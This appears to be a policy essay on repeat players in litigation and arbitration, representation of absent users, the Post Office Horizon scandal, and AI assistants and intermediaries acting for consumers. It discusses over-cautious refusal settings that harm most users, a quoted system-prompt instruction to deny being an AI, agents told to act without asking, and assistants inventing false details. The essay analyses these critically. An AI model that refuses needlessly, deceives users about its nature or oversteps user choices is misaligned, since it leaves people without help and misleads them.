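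Galanter cites a study of disputes between American car manufacturers and their dealers. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, if the facts were bad for the dealer and a ruling would guide later cases. When the facts favoured the dealer, the manufacturer could settle. This produced a series of precedents that favoured the manufacturers. Australia's welfare department similarly avoided precedents by not appealing the tribunal's rulings against Robodebt.

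Even a good rule may change little if nobody enforces it. Galanter argues that experienced companies can tell which rules will affect everyday practice and which will remain symbolic. They can concede the symbolic ones and save their money for fighting the others.

### Lempert's objection

Lempert (1999), in *A Classic at 25*, replied that nobody had shown that repetition itself matters. Most parties that return to court are also rich or powerful, and governments have influence over who becomes a judge. Poor people who return seem to gain nothing. For example, defendants with earlier convictions do worse at trial and receive longer sentences. Galanter had acknowledged such exceptions, but Lempert thought they suggested that repetition generally helps only parties who already have money and power.

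Testing this would require comparing powerful parties who return to the same forum with equally powerful parties who do not. Only one study that Lempert reviewed came close to making this comparison. It found no consistent benefit from repetition for Russian businesses, but it examined how they managed disputes, not whether they won in court.

Lempert also doubted that court records could show who comes out ahead. Companies can raise their win rate by settling the claims they expect to lose, just as an organisation can lower its reversal rate by conceding early. A claimant who accepts a generous settlement has also won something, even if the company has avoided a precedent. A high win rate may also be deserved, since if 95% of the debts that businesses take to small claims courts are genuine, winning 90% of the cases is no sign of favouritism. One study that Lempert cites counted a business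 as successful only if the court awarded at least half of what it had asked for, and found that businesses had no advantage over individuals on that measure.

### What the arbitration records show

Arbitration provides better evidence than most courts because California requires arbitration providers to publish basic facts about disputes under company-written contracts. The American Arbitration Association, a large provider, publishes these facts for its cases nationwide. These contracts remain common, and Horton (2025) collected 582 clauses requiring arbitration from Fortune 500 companies.

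*An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) analysed 1,213 awards in disputes between employees and employers. *After the Revolution* (Horton and Chandrasekher, 2015) examined consumer cases from the same provider, and *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution* (Horton and Chandrasekher, 2016) examined later employment cases. All three studies counted any award of money as a win, however small.

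| Study | Awards | Wins against companies with one case | Wins against companies with more than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, 2003–2007 (Colvin) | 1,213 | 31.6% | 16.9% |
| Consumers, 2009–2013 (Horton and Chandrasekher) | 1,407 | 42% | 31% |
| Employees, 2009–2013 (Horton and Chandrasekher) | 1,082 | 22.5% | 16.1% |

Colvin then adjusted for the year, whether the employee had a lawyer, and whether the employer and arbitrator had more than one case together. After these adjustments, an employee's odds of winning were about 49% lower against a repeat employer. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 31.6% chance of winning means odds of 0.316 / 0.684, or 0.46. Reducing these odds by 49% gives 0.24, which is a 19% chance of winning, about two-fifths lower than 31.6%.

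The records do not include the legal basis of each claim, so Colvin could not check whether repeat employers faced weaker claims. Colvin suggests several innocent explanations, including that large employers may treat their staff more fairly, or may have internal complaints procedures that settle the good claims before they reach arbitration.

A more troubling possibility is that arbitrators favour employers who might hire them again. Employees facing repeat employers won 12.0% of cases in which the employer and arbitrator had more than one case together and 18.6% of the others. This difference might also arise because employers learn which arbitrators to choose, as brokerage firms do in securities arbitration.

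Horton and Chandrasekher doubted this part of Colvin's findings. They divided companies into five groups by number of appearances in the records and compared each group with companies that appeared only once.

| How often the company arbitrated | Consumers' odds of winning, relative to a company with one case | Employees' odds of winning, relative to a company with one case |
|---|---|---|
| Low (2–11 cases in the consumer study) | 0.95, within chance | 0.80, within chance |
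| Middle (12–127) | 0.90, within chance | 0.88, within chance |
| High (128–276) | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Very high (more than 276) | 0.06 | 0.42 |

Only the companies that arbitrated most had a clear advantage. Once companies were grouped by how often they arbitrated, a previous meeting between company and arbitrator no longer made a detectable difference. The most frequent companies accounted for 23% of consumer awards but 64% of those in which the company had met the arbitrator more than once. Horton and Chandrasekher concluded that earlier researchers had probably mistaken these companies' success for favouritism by arbitrators.

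That conclusion is reasonable but uncertain. The consumer study estimated that consumers had 37% lower odds of winning when the company and arbitrator were among those that had met most often, but the margin of error included both a much larger effect and no effect.

The law professor Christopher Drahozal defended arbitration in a *Statement for the Record* to the Senate Judiciary Committee, arguing that businesses win at least as often in comparable court cases as in arbitration. If so, moving disputes to court would not remove the gap between companies and individuals. But a company can be a repeat player in court too, so the comparison does not show that the gap is fair.

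### Experience or the company itself

Horton and Chandrasekher thought the advantage most likely came from skill acquired in the forum. Consumers won 17% of their cases against the companies that arbitrated most often in 2011, 9% in 2012 and 3% in 2013, as one would expect if the companies were improving with practice. Wealth alone did not seem to explain the advantage. T-Mobile, Verizon and Wells Fargo could also afford excellent lawyers, but they arbitrated less often and did no better than companies with a single case.

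However, the two highest groups in the consumer study contained only six companies, among them Citibank and the phone company AT&T Mobility. Anything else those six had in common could produce the same pattern. Three of them promised $7,500 to customers who won more in arbitration than the company's last offer, which could have led the companies to settle strong claims and customers to gamble on weak ones. Horton and Chandrasekher doubted that $7,500 was enough to matter, since the average claim against these companies was about $34,000. In the employment study, the most frequent employers settled or otherwise ended 68% of their cases before an award, compared with 74% for employers with one case. One would expect the opposite if the frequent employers were settling all the strong claims.

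The same two researchers later tested the question directly, using 4,570 consumer awards. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Chanrasekhar & Horton paper examines the source of the repeat player effect*, the companies' characteristics fitted the results better than their experience did. This goes against the researchers' earlier reading and supports Lempert's objection, though the abstract does not identify the characteristics. A company might win because it has more money, or because it treats customers well and so few of them have good claims.

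How much a representative for users can offset a company's advantage depends on why the company wins. A specialist office can build up experience within a few years, but it is unlikely ever to match a large company's budget. If the company wins because it resolves good complaints early, there may be nothing for the office to correct.

### Lawyers who return on the user's side

Employees can hire experienced lawyers, and those who do seem to benefit. In the employment awards that Horton and Chandrasekher studied, employees without a lawyer won 7% of the time. Those whose lawyer appeared only once in the records won 19% of the time, and those whose lawyer appeared more than once won 28%. Unlike the eviction trials, this comparison involved no lottery, so part of the difference probably comes from lawyers turning down weak cases. After adjustments, the benefit of having any lawyer was clearer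 than the extra benefit of having an experienced one.

*Arbitration Nation*, a later study by the same researchers, covers 40,775 cases from four providers between 2010 and 2016. Companies that returned did well, but so did law firms that returned on behalf of claimants. In several settings, having lawyers with arbitration experience affected the chance of winning more than any other factor. *Arbitration Nation* urges lawmakers to create a bounty for winning a case in arbitration, to encourage skilled lawyers to bring claims there. Colvin had doubted that there were enough such lawyers to do for employees what trade unions do for their members.

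Appearing often does not guarantee quality. In the consumer study, people represented by the most frequent lawyers did much worse than people with no lawyer. One law firm handled all 76 of the cases with the most frequent lawyers, and it apparently filed the same standard complaint against lenders for clients in debt.

A lawyer can also give the company practice at defending claims. In 2011 the US Supreme Court made it much easier for companies to ban class actions, in which one case covers many people with the same complaint. Some lawyers responded by filing large numbers of individual claims against the same company. Horton and Chandrasekher argue that this made some companies even more experienced opponents without putting them under the pressure of a class action. An office that handled users' complaints about an AI system one at a time could likewise give the company experience without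 that pressure.

Companies may also try to stop claimants from learning from one another. Resnik, Garlock and Wang (2020) describe arbitration clauses that forbid disclosure, which some judges have refused to enforce but many have allowed. The company still knows what happened in all its cases, but a new claimant may have no way to learn how earlier ones ended.

Galanter's preferred remedy was to organise individuals into groups that could act together. Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead* says he thought this more likely to lead to other reforms than changing the rules, improving the courts or providing more lawyers. A group can keep records, spread risk and justify spending more on a case because its members' stakes are combined. It also has a reason to care about precedent. If 10,000 customers each lose $500 through the same practice, the company has $5 million at stake, while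 each customer has only $500. A body acting for all of them could afford to spend as much as the company.

### Lawyers who lead mass litigation

American courts already have something close to this arrangement. When thousands of people around the country bring similar lawsuits, for example over a defective product, one federal judge may manage all the cases until they are ready for trial. This procedure, called multidistrict litigation, covers more than a third of civil cases in the federal courts. The judge appoints experienced lawyers to lead the claimants' side, and a small group of lawyers gets these positions again and again.

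Critics argue that these lawyers can collude with one another and with the companies' lawyers. A claimant will probably never hire the lead lawyer again, but the lawyers on both sides expect to meet in future cases. Suppose one settlement would pay claimants $500 million and their lawyers $50 million, and another would pay them $450 million and $70 million. The second costs the company $30 million less and pays the claimants' lawyers $20 million more, so the company and those lawyers both have a reason to prefer it. The claimants get $50 million less and may never learn that a better settlement was possible. Lempert had warned that specialist lawyers might sell out one-shot clients in this way, and would be less likely to do it to a wealthy client who could bring them more work.

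Bradt and Rave (2019), in *It's Good to Have the 'Haves' on Your Side*, accept that these risks are real but think they may be worth running. In multidistrict litigation, claims remain formally separate but in practice proceed as a group. Bradt and Rave argue that this lets the lead lawyers litigate for favorable legal rules more effectively than they could in a class action or an individual lawsuit. A lawyer with thousands of similar claims has nearly as much reason as the company to care about a ruling that affects all those claims.

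Both sides could be right, since the long working relationships that make a lawyer effective also create the opportunity to collude. A judge could reduce the temptation by reviewing the lead lawyers' fees separately from the settlement. Claimants would be safer still if someone who did not expect to work with either group of lawyers compared the settlement with the value of similar past claims.

### Consumer advocates in utility regulation

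A public office can return to the same forum without depending on a share of each settlement. Many US states have a consumer advocate who represents households when an electricity, gas or water company asks regulators to approve its prices. Regulators generally allow prices that cover the company's costs and give its shareholders a fair return, so much of the argument is about what return is fair.

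Suppose shareholders have invested $5 billion and the company asks for a return of 10%. Reducing it to 9.5% would save customers $25 million a year, ignoring taxes. If the company serves a million households, each saves $25, far too little to justify hiring an economist. But if a consumer advocate's office could secure the reduction by spending $500,000, customers would save 50 times that amount in the first year. At the next review, the same office could check whether the company's earlier forecasts had come true. It could also contest a small item because the method used to calculate it would apply to larger ones later.

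Simply comparing states with and without such an office could give a misleading picture of its effect, because a state may have created its advocate in response to high prices. It would be better to measure how the returns that regulators allowed changed after the office opened, compare that with the change over the same period in similar states that had no such office, and check whether other reforms happened at the same time.

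The arrangement also depends on a hearing that the company cannot avoid, because it needs permission to raise its prices. An AI developer can usually change its model or terms of use without asking a regulator, so an office for AI users might have to wait for a complaint or a lawsuit before it had a proceeding to take part in.

### An AI developer as the returning party

The evidence on repeat players is mainly about employers, banks and phone companies, so applying it to AI developers is an inference. A developer seems to have most of the advantages Galanter describes. It can collect complaints from all its users and, if its privacy terms allow, read the conversations behind them. If 400 people report that a chatbot gave them the wrong deadline for responding to an eviction claim, the developer can see a pattern that no single user could see. It also writes the terms of use, and its staff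 may deal regularly with the same regulators.

Unlike an employer defending a past dismissal, a developer can change the product in dispute between one complaint and the next. Suppose it compensates the first of the 400 users and retrains the model. If the new version gives the right deadline, every later user benefits, and sooner than a court could have arranged. But some of the other 399 may already have lost their homes, and those who did not save their conversations may be unable to prove what the chatbot told them, because it now gives the right answer. The developer might also correct only the answer to the question in the complaint and leave similar mistakes in place.

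A developer could also influence legal rules by choosing which cases to settle. If it feared that a court would hold it responsible for its AI system's bad legal advice, it could settle with the user who had the best evidence and let a weaker case go to judgment. A ruling in its favour might then discourage people with better claims from suing.

A standing representative could counter some of this by keeping its own file of complaints, with the date, model version and full conversation for each. It would need its clients' permission to use what it learned from one case in another, and a settlement that required silence could prevent it from doing so. It would also need enough money to continue a test case after the developer had offered to pay in full. Victoria Legal Aid continued Deanna Amato's case after the government had cancelled her debt. But another client might need the money and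 want to accept the offer, and their lawyer would then have to give up the chance to set a precedent.

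## Whom the intermediary speaks for

A lawyer with one client can ask whether the client would rather accept a settlement or continue the case to seek a precedent. An intermediary that represents all the users of an AI system cannot decide what to pursue so easily, because the users want different things and most of them have never heard of the intermediary. Even an honest and competent intermediary may push for something that many users would oppose.

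### Authorisation and accountability

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin compared several accounts of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). On one account, people become representatives when others authorise them to act on their behalf, for example in an election. On another, representatives must be accountable, meaning that they eventually answer to the people they acted for. Pitkin found both incomplete because they cover how representation starts and ends, but not what a representative should do in between. She argued that representatives should act in the interests of the people they represent while remaining responsive to them. Representatives may go against those people's wishes, but then owe them a good explanation.

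The users of an AI system can seldom authorise or dismiss its auditor, whereas a tenant who hires a lawyer can do both. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish between answering to those who entrusted you with power and to those your actions affect. An auditor hired by an AI company answers to the company, but the users suffer if the auditor overlooks a fault.

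### Acting for people who cannot act themselves

Holding someone to account normally includes being able to punish them, which weak people cannot do to powerful ones. Rubenstein (2007), in *Accountability in an Unequal World*, therefore proposed "surrogate accountability", in which a third party holds the powerful to account on behalf of the weak. Dania (2021), in *Democratic Accountability in a 'Demos' Less Global Space*, explains that the surrogate can agree standards with the powerful party, check whether it has met them, or impose a sanction. With an AI system, a consumer group might negotiate the standard, an auditor test the system, and a regulator fine the company.

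Rubenstein calls this a second-best arrangement and considers it usually inferior to ordinary accountability. One defect is that the people it is meant to help cannot punish the surrogate. In an example Dania quotes, campaign groups punish the World Bank for failing to protect Chinese peasants from the effects of its projects, but the peasants cannot punish the campaign groups.

Another weakness is that users may learn less than before. Rubenstein observes that the more people themselves take part in sanctioning the powerful, the more reason the powerful have to persuade them that the standards have been met. If only a regulator can punish an AI company, the company needs to convince only the regulator.

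Rubenstein would judge surrogates by how closely their actions match what people would have done for themselves, including the information people would have gathered and the sanctions they would have imposed. This test is hard to apply to non-expert users because nobody can observe what they would have demanded if they had understood the system, so the intermediary has to guess.

Surrogates sometimes misjudge what the people they represent want. *Accountability-by-proxy in transnational non-state governance* (2012) examines schemes in which consumers and activists press for better labour standards on behalf of workers in poorer countries. In some cases, the workers did not seem to welcome the resulting policies.

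Rubenstein (2014) describes a more serious case in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*. Two campaign groups, Enough and Global Witness, helped write a 2010 US law on minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo. Companies had to show that any such minerals in their products had not contributed to the conflict there. Academics and activists warned that mining companies would leave and tens of thousands of miners would lose their jobs. Rubenstein concludes that this seems largely to have happened, though Enough disagrees. Congolese organisations estimated that the law had significantly harmed between 5 and 12 million miners and dependants.

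Most such groups deny representing anyone, so it is hard to accuse them of representing people badly. In one survey that Rubenstein cites, fewer than 10% of international campaign groups claimed to speak for people or organisations in poorer countries. Rubenstein therefore proposes asking whether they misuse their power. The same question would apply to an AI evaluator that claims only to test models. It has promised users nothing, but its choices will determine what they get if governments adopt its tests as the legal standard.

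### Two groups of users and one standard

Suppose an intermediary has to approve one setting for a medical assistant that 1,000 people use. The assistant accurately estimates the probability that each of its answers is right, and the setting determines how high that probability must be for it to answer rather than refuse. Eight hundred users have minor complaints and no easy way to see a doctor. They gain 1 point from a right answer and lose 1 point from a wrong one. The other 200 take several medicines, so a wrong answer could be dangerous. They also gain 1 point from a right answer, but they lose 9 from a wrong one. A refusal is worth 0 points to everyone.

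If an answer has probability *p* of being right and a mistake costs *L* points, the answer is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. It does more good than a refusal only when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

The assistant should therefore answer people with minor complaints whenever it is more than 50% sure, and people on several medicines only when it is more than 90% sure. Suppose that, for every 100 questions from each group, it is 95% sure of 60 answers, 75% sure of 30 and 55% sure of 10.

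| Setting | Refusals | Wrong answers | Points for a user with minor complaints | Points for a user on several medicines | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 15 | 70 | −50 | 46.0 |
| Answer if at least 75% sure | 10 | 10.5 | 69 | −15 | 52.2 |
| Answer if at least 95% sure | 40 | 3 | 54 | 30 | 49.2 |

In a vote, the 800 users with minor complaints would choose to have everything answered, though each would gain only one point. An intermediary seeking the highest average would choose the 75% setting, and one seeking to protect whoever fared worst would choose the 95% setting. All three choices rest on the same correct figures, so more testing would not settle the disagreement. The points are also open to dispute, because someone had to decide that a dangerous mistake is nine times as bad as a harmless one.

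Letting each user choose a setting would remove much of the conflict. But a user who does not know that two of their medicines interact may choose the wrong setting, and some decisions, such as whether to release a model, apply to everyone.

### Horizon and the subpostmasters

Several representatives competed to speak for the people caught up in Britain's Post Office scandal. In 2000, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, regularly had to compare their cash and stock with Horizon's figures. If a branch held less than Horizon showed, the Post Office demanded the difference. The Post Office also obtained convictions against hundreds of people that courts later held to be wrongful, according to the High Court's *Lee Castleton v Post Office Ltd Anor* (2026).

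The High Court (2019) found that Horizon gave subpostmasters no way to dispute a figure that looked wrong. To keep trading, they had to declare their accounts complete, including any sums they disputed, and then phone a helpline. The Post Office treated the disputed sums as debts anyway, and usually the best it offered was time to pay. It told staff to take a complaint no further unless the caller could give the day and time of the alleged fault, but subpostmasters could not get enough data from Horizon to do this. When one of the Post Office's own auditors tried to find the cause of shortfalls at a branch, the Post Office refused him the documents he needed.

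Some people turned to their member of parliament, who had the authority to ask questions but no means of checking the answers. Pamela Stubbs, one of six lead claimants in the later court case, said that the Post Office had promised her MP a full investigation, but that neither she nor the MP ever saw any results. According to the extract in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation*, the investigation seemed to have consisted only of Fujitsu asserting that nothing was wrong with the equipment.

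The National Federation of SubPostmasters, a former trade union, had the longest-standing claim to speak for subpostmasters. In August 2013 its general secretary, George Thomson, sent the Post Office terms for a 15-year contract. The Post Office would pay the federation a total of £30.5 million, by the High Court's calculation, and the federation would stop being a union if necessary. Thomson wanted the federation's future settled before the federation accepted the Post Office's plans for its branches, which included raising compensation for subpostmasters from 18 to 26 months' pay. The High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found that the federation had put its members' interests well below its own.

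The Post Office and the federation signed an agreement in July 2015. It barred the federation from doing anything likely to damage the Post Office's reputation and let the Post Office reclaim its grants if it did. Supporting a lawsuit against the Post Office would have put that money at risk. The Post Office then told the court that the body representing subpostmasters nationwide did not support the claimants. Fraser was unimpressed and concluded that the Post Office effectively controlled the federation.

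Company funding is a familiar way for a representative body to be captured, but Thomson's proposal would also have weakened the members' influence over the federation. It would have replaced the membership fee with a charge that the Post Office collected from every subpostmaster and passed on to the federation. The federation would then have lost no income when a dissatisfied member resigned.

Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, had the expertise that subpostmasters and MPs lacked. The Post Office hired it in 2012 under pressure from MPs. In July 2013 Second Sight reported that it had so far found no system-wide problem with Horizon, but that two bugs had affected 76 branches. The Post Office could quote the first finding and campaigners the second. Second Sight later told a parliamentary committee that the Post Office had not given it full access to prosecution files. The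 Post Office ended Second Sight's contract in 2015, and subpostmasters had no power to prevent this.

Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, began campaigning in 2003. RTÉ credits him with founding the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, which started in 2009. Between 2016 and 2019, 555 current and former subpostmasters sued the Post Office together. Each had chosen to join the case, and they could ask a judge to order the Post Office to hand over documents. The Post Office resisted, and the judge, Fraser, described a "culture of excessive secrecy". In December 2019 he ruled that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could cause false shortfalls and had done so.

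| Representative | What it told people about Horizon | Who could stop its work |
|---|---|---|
| The federation | That the system was robust | The Post Office, by withdrawing or reclaiming grants |
| Second Sight | That it had found two bugs but, at first, no system-wide problem | The Post Office, by ending the contract |
| The campaigners | That the system could create false shortfalls | The claimants, by settling, or their funders, by withdrawing |

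The campaigners' independence was expensive because they relied on litigation funders, who pay for a case in return for a share of the proceeds. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, and *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) reports that legal costs and repayments to funders took a significant part of what claimants received. Many of the people who benefited had not sued. RTÉ reports that about 10,000 people are eligible for compensation, roughly 18 times the number of claimants. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that by October 2026 more than £1.7 billion had been spent on redress and 87% of claims had been settled.

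Bates and the other claimants acted as surrogates for the people who had not sued, though nobody had authorised them to. They served most of these people well, but the subpostmasters' interests differed. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) notes that the Post Office held some people liable for small sums, while others went to prison. Someone who had lost £500 might reasonably have preferred a quick, confidential payment, whereas someone with a conviction needed a public finding that Horizon was unreliable.

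The public inquiry published its first volume, on human suffering and compensation, in July 2025. It found that senior people at the Post Office should have known that Horizon was faulty (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) reported in June that the rest would not appear before September. Fraser's judgment therefore remains the best official source on the federation.

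### Electing the representative

If subpostmasters or AI users could vote a representative out, they would have a sanction that Rubenstein's surrogates do not face. But people who cannot judge the work may vote out the wrong person. Stephenson and Gersen (2014) argue in *Over-Accountability* that even fully rational citizens with imperfect information will sometimes reward bad actions over good ones, and that accountability then makes matters worse.

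Suppose users elect an auditor, and half of all candidates are diligent and half are lazy. A diligent auditor finds a serious fault in 30% of systems, while a lazy one never finds any. If the auditor reports no fault, the chance that they are diligent falls from 50% to

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 41%

Users would then do better to elect a newcomer, who has a 50% chance of being diligent. A diligent auditor who truthfully reports that a system is sound would lose the job, and so has a reason to exaggerate a minor fault.

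Elections are better suited to questions that users can answer. Users of the medical assistant know whether they take several medicines and whether they can easily see a doctor, so they can choose between a candidate who favours answering freely and one who favours caution. The 200 users at greater risk would still be outvoted, unless the rules reserved them a seat or required their consent to the riskiest setting.

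### Duties of loyalty

The law already imposes a duty of loyalty on many human representatives, including lawyers, trustees and company directors. They must avoid conflicts between their own interests and those of the people they act for, and they may not profit secretly from their position. In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case from 1726, a trustee held a market lease for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The court made him give it up, even though the child could not have had it otherwise.

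Such a strict rule helps people who cannot judge the representative's work, because the court does not have to judge it either, only whether the representative had a conflict or made a profit. A duty of this kind would have given subpostmasters an argument against Thomson's terms, which tied an improvement in their compensation to the federation's own income. But they would have had to know about the terms, and the 2015 agreement was confidential until the Post Office released it 17 months after signing.

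Loyalty gives less guidance when the people represented disagree. A lawyer can usually turn away a new client whose interests conflict with those of an existing one. A trustee with several beneficiaries cannot turn any of them away, and the law requires the trustee to treat them even-handedly. The medical assistant's intermediary is more like the trustee. Even-handedness would stop it from ignoring the 200 users on several medicines, but would not determine whether it should choose the 75% setting or the 95% one.

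### A right to change representative

Subpostmasters who distrusted the federation found another representative, but the first judgment came 16 years after Bates began his campaign. They had to build an organisation and find investors, while the federation kept its grants and its status. Changing representative would be a stronger sanction if the money and the right to be consulted moved with the user. For example, AI companies could pay into a common fund, and each user could choose which accredited body received their share.

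The right to leave would work best for users with a clear complaint about their representative, such as its refusal to take up their case. Users who could not tell good work from bad might choose whichever body advertised most or promised the largest payouts. Most users would probably never choose at all, so the rule for assigning them to a representative would matter more than the right to leave. Having several competing representatives would also let a company cite the most agreeable one, as the Post Office did with the federation.

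### Published reasons

An intermediary could also be required to publish the reasons for its decisions. Most users would not read them, but a few specialists could read them on everyone's behalf. This would help with a weakness that Cofone and Strandburg identify in organisations that run automated systems. They may put too little effort into preventing errors that are hard to see, and too much into preventing those that people notice. For example, officials may worry more about releasing a defendant who commits another crime than about needlessly detaining many others.

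Cofone and Strandburg assume for their analysis that the body overseeing these organisations does its job, but acknowledge that ensuring this is difficult. An overseer has similar temptations. Newspapers are more likely to report a medical assistant's wrong answer about a drug than a needless refusal. An intermediary worried about its reputation might therefore choose the 95% setting and call it the safe choice, even though 80% of users would be better off with either of the other settings.

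If the intermediary had to publish the number of refusals and wrong answers for each group of users under each setting, a doctor or a patients' charity could see which groups its caution had harmed. It could also publish the points it had assigned to each outcome and any objections it had received. Cofone and Strandburg suggest giving different audiences different information. The intermediary could then show its test questions only to another qualified body, so that the company could not train its model on them.

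The reasons given for a decision can be pretexts, and users may not be able to tell. In May 2016 Mark Baker used freedom of information law to ask for the federation's agreement with the Post Office. The Post Office first withheld it, citing commercial interests. In July it said it intended to publish the agreement later, and in August it said it had always planned to. Either reason might have satisfied someone who saw only one letter. Fraser had the whole correspondence and the agreement's confidentiality clause, and did not believe that the Post Office had always meant to publish.

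## AI assistants as the user's representative

Few users would read an intermediary's published reasons, but an AI assistant could read them for anyone who asked. It could also question other systems, draft complaints and negotiate, for much less than a lawyer charges. Whitt (2025), in *Rise of the Knowmebots*, proposes that people use personal AI assistants to contest decisions that companies and governments make about them, such as refusing a loan. Whitt traces the idea to a 1988 paper by the internet pioneers Robert Kahn and Vint Cerf, who imagined programs that would move between databases carrying out a user's wishes. Stanford HAI's *Advancing the Case for Data Intermediaries* (2022) describes a similar "trusted digital agent" that would negotiate how companies may use a person's data.

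Whitt argues that such an assistant needs both the ability to act for its user and a relationship that keeps it loyal. Its ability to act depends partly on the companies it deals with. Personal assistants have no standard way to connect to and query a company's decision system, so for now they can do little more than an ordinary customer can.

### One complaint, step by step

Suppose a bank replaces Lena's credit card after fraud. She asks the bank's chatbot whether her automatic payments will carry over to the new account number, and it says they will. They do not, and the bank charges her $60 in late fees and interest. She asks her own AI assistant for help.

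The assistant receives Lena's saved chat, two statements and the card agreement. Working from outside the bank, it recalculates the charges, which are correct under the agreement, and finds an instruction there for customers to set up payments again when their account number changes. It also puts Lena's question to the bank's chatbot in 40 different wordings, and six of the replies repeat the mistake. These replies are good evidence of a fault, but they do not show how often other customers get the wrong answer. Even 40 correct replies would not have cleared the bank, because it could have fixed the chatbot since Lena used it.

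The assistant reports to Lena that the chatbot contradicted the agreement, that the fault seems to persist, and that it cannot tell whether the bank knew about the fault. It also drafts a complaint. Lena must check every statement in the draft, since an assistant may add a plausible but false detail, such as a phone call she never made. She must also decide which documents to share and what would satisfy her.

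She can send the complaint to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal agency that forwards complaints to financial companies. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) explains that a company should respond within 15 days, or within 60 if it needs longer. The company decides whether to offer a remedy. In 2025, companies closed 12% of credit card complaints with money, 19% with another remedy such as a corrected record, and 63% with only an explanation.

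US law lets an agent or representative complain for a consumer, but the definition does not mention software. In 2025, companies returned about 63,200 complaints, saying that an unauthorised third party was involved. Lena would therefore be safer submitting the complaint herself. If the bank offers her $30, the assistant could search the CFPB's public database for similar complaints against the same bank. This would give her some of a repeat player's knowledge when she decides whether to accept.

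### Auditing the hidden instructions

Lena's assistant cannot see the system prompt that the bank gave its chatbot. A system prompt contains a developer's instructions to a general-purpose model about what role to play, what to refuse and what to keep from users. Developers rarely publish these prompts. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products from the user's point of view, using copies leaked or published online.

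The audit covered eight subjects: honesty about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, respect for the user's choices, handling of unsafe requests, prevention of harm, and fairness. Auditors marked each relevant instruction as protective or problematic, and ignored instructions that only made the product work. For example, they marked "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant" as problematic.

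Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed instructions to mark. Six trained people then rejected weak proposals and added instructions that the model had missed. Finally, three experts reviewed the results and kept a problematic label only if all three agreed.

Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 had one for each of the eight subjects. In 34 products, at least one instruction worked against users. The most common problems concerned users' choices, often because a coding assistant or other agent had instructions to act without asking first. The average number of protective instructions per product rose from 15.0 in 2024 to 38.4 in late 2025. But the prompts also grew, from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, so the density of protective instructions fell from roughly 1.7 per 1,000 characters to under 1.3.

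Counting instructions therefore favours long prompts. Anthropic ranked first, with an average of 62.3 protective instructions per product, but an Anthropic model produced the initial list of these instructions. People checked the list, but the model may have been better at spotting protections worded the way Anthropic words them. Repeating that first step with another company's model would show whether this affected the ranking.

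AISPA also examines the instructions developers give a model, not the model's behavior. The instruction "NEVER lie or make things up" counts as protective, but a model can still make things up despite it. A product with no instruction about unsafe requests may still refuse them because of its training.

If developers published their prompts, a personal assistant could do much of the first round of checking for its user. Lin and colleagues instead propose that developers submit prompts confidentially to independent auditors, who would certify those that pass. This would protect trade secrets and make it harder for attackers to exploit the prompts, but users would again have to trust an auditor they did not choose.

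### Whether AI help changes the result

The best evidence that AI helps people who complain comes from the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, ran detection software on more than 1.1 million complaints from 2015 to March 2024. By the end of that period, the software classed 9.8% of complaints as very likely written with AI. After the release of ChatGPT, companies granted some relief in 49.3% of the complaints very likely written with AI and in 39.9% of those that people had probably written themselves.

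People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers looked for something that affected AI use but not the company's decision. They used how many households in the complainant's postal area had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Neither predicted relief before ChatGPT existed, which supports the method but doesn't prove it sound. They estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points.

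In three further experiments, 1,010 people rated how likely they would be to compensate the writers of complaints. They gave higher ratings when ChatGPT had edited a complaint for clarity or tone, although the facts were the same. This helps people who write poorly, but it also means that companies had been treating equally valid complaints differently because of their style. If everyone's complaints become equally polished, the advantage may disappear.

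Complaints to the CFPB have since risen sharply, from about 1.7 million in 2023 to 6.6 million in 2025. The CFPB blames misuse by credit repair firms and others, and its figures do not show how much AI contributed. The Consumer Federation of America's *Trump's CFPB to Nearly a Million Americans* (2025) argues that companies are refusing more complaints because they no longer fear the agency. The campaign group's figures for the latest months probably exaggerate this trend, since many recent complaints were still open. But if the group is right about the cause, better-written complaints will not make up for a weak regulator.

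AI seems to help less in court. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that the share of US federal civil cases brought by people without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% after it. The study then looked for signs of AI writing, such as unusually even sentence lengths, in complaints from two large categories of cases. Complaints with strong signs of AI cited more law than the others, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. The study found no detectable difference in how often the two groups of plaintiffs won.

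This does not show that AI harmed anyone's case. It may have encouraged people with weaker claims to sue, and the method is most likely to catch people who paste in AI text without editing it. The two studies are also compatible. A bank employee can correct a mistake after reading a clear account of it, whereas a judge has to dismiss a case the court has no power to hear, however well the complaint is written. Even if the success rate is unchanged, more people may win because more people sue.

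Both studies measured outcomes, while research on AI in legal aid offices has focused more on the staff. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2024), Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim gave legal aid workers access to AI tools and asked about their experience. Most said the tools made them more productive, but the study did not measure whether their clients won more cases. The time saved could still matter a great deal to offices that turn most applicants away. An office could check this by recording how many more people it helped and how their cases ended.

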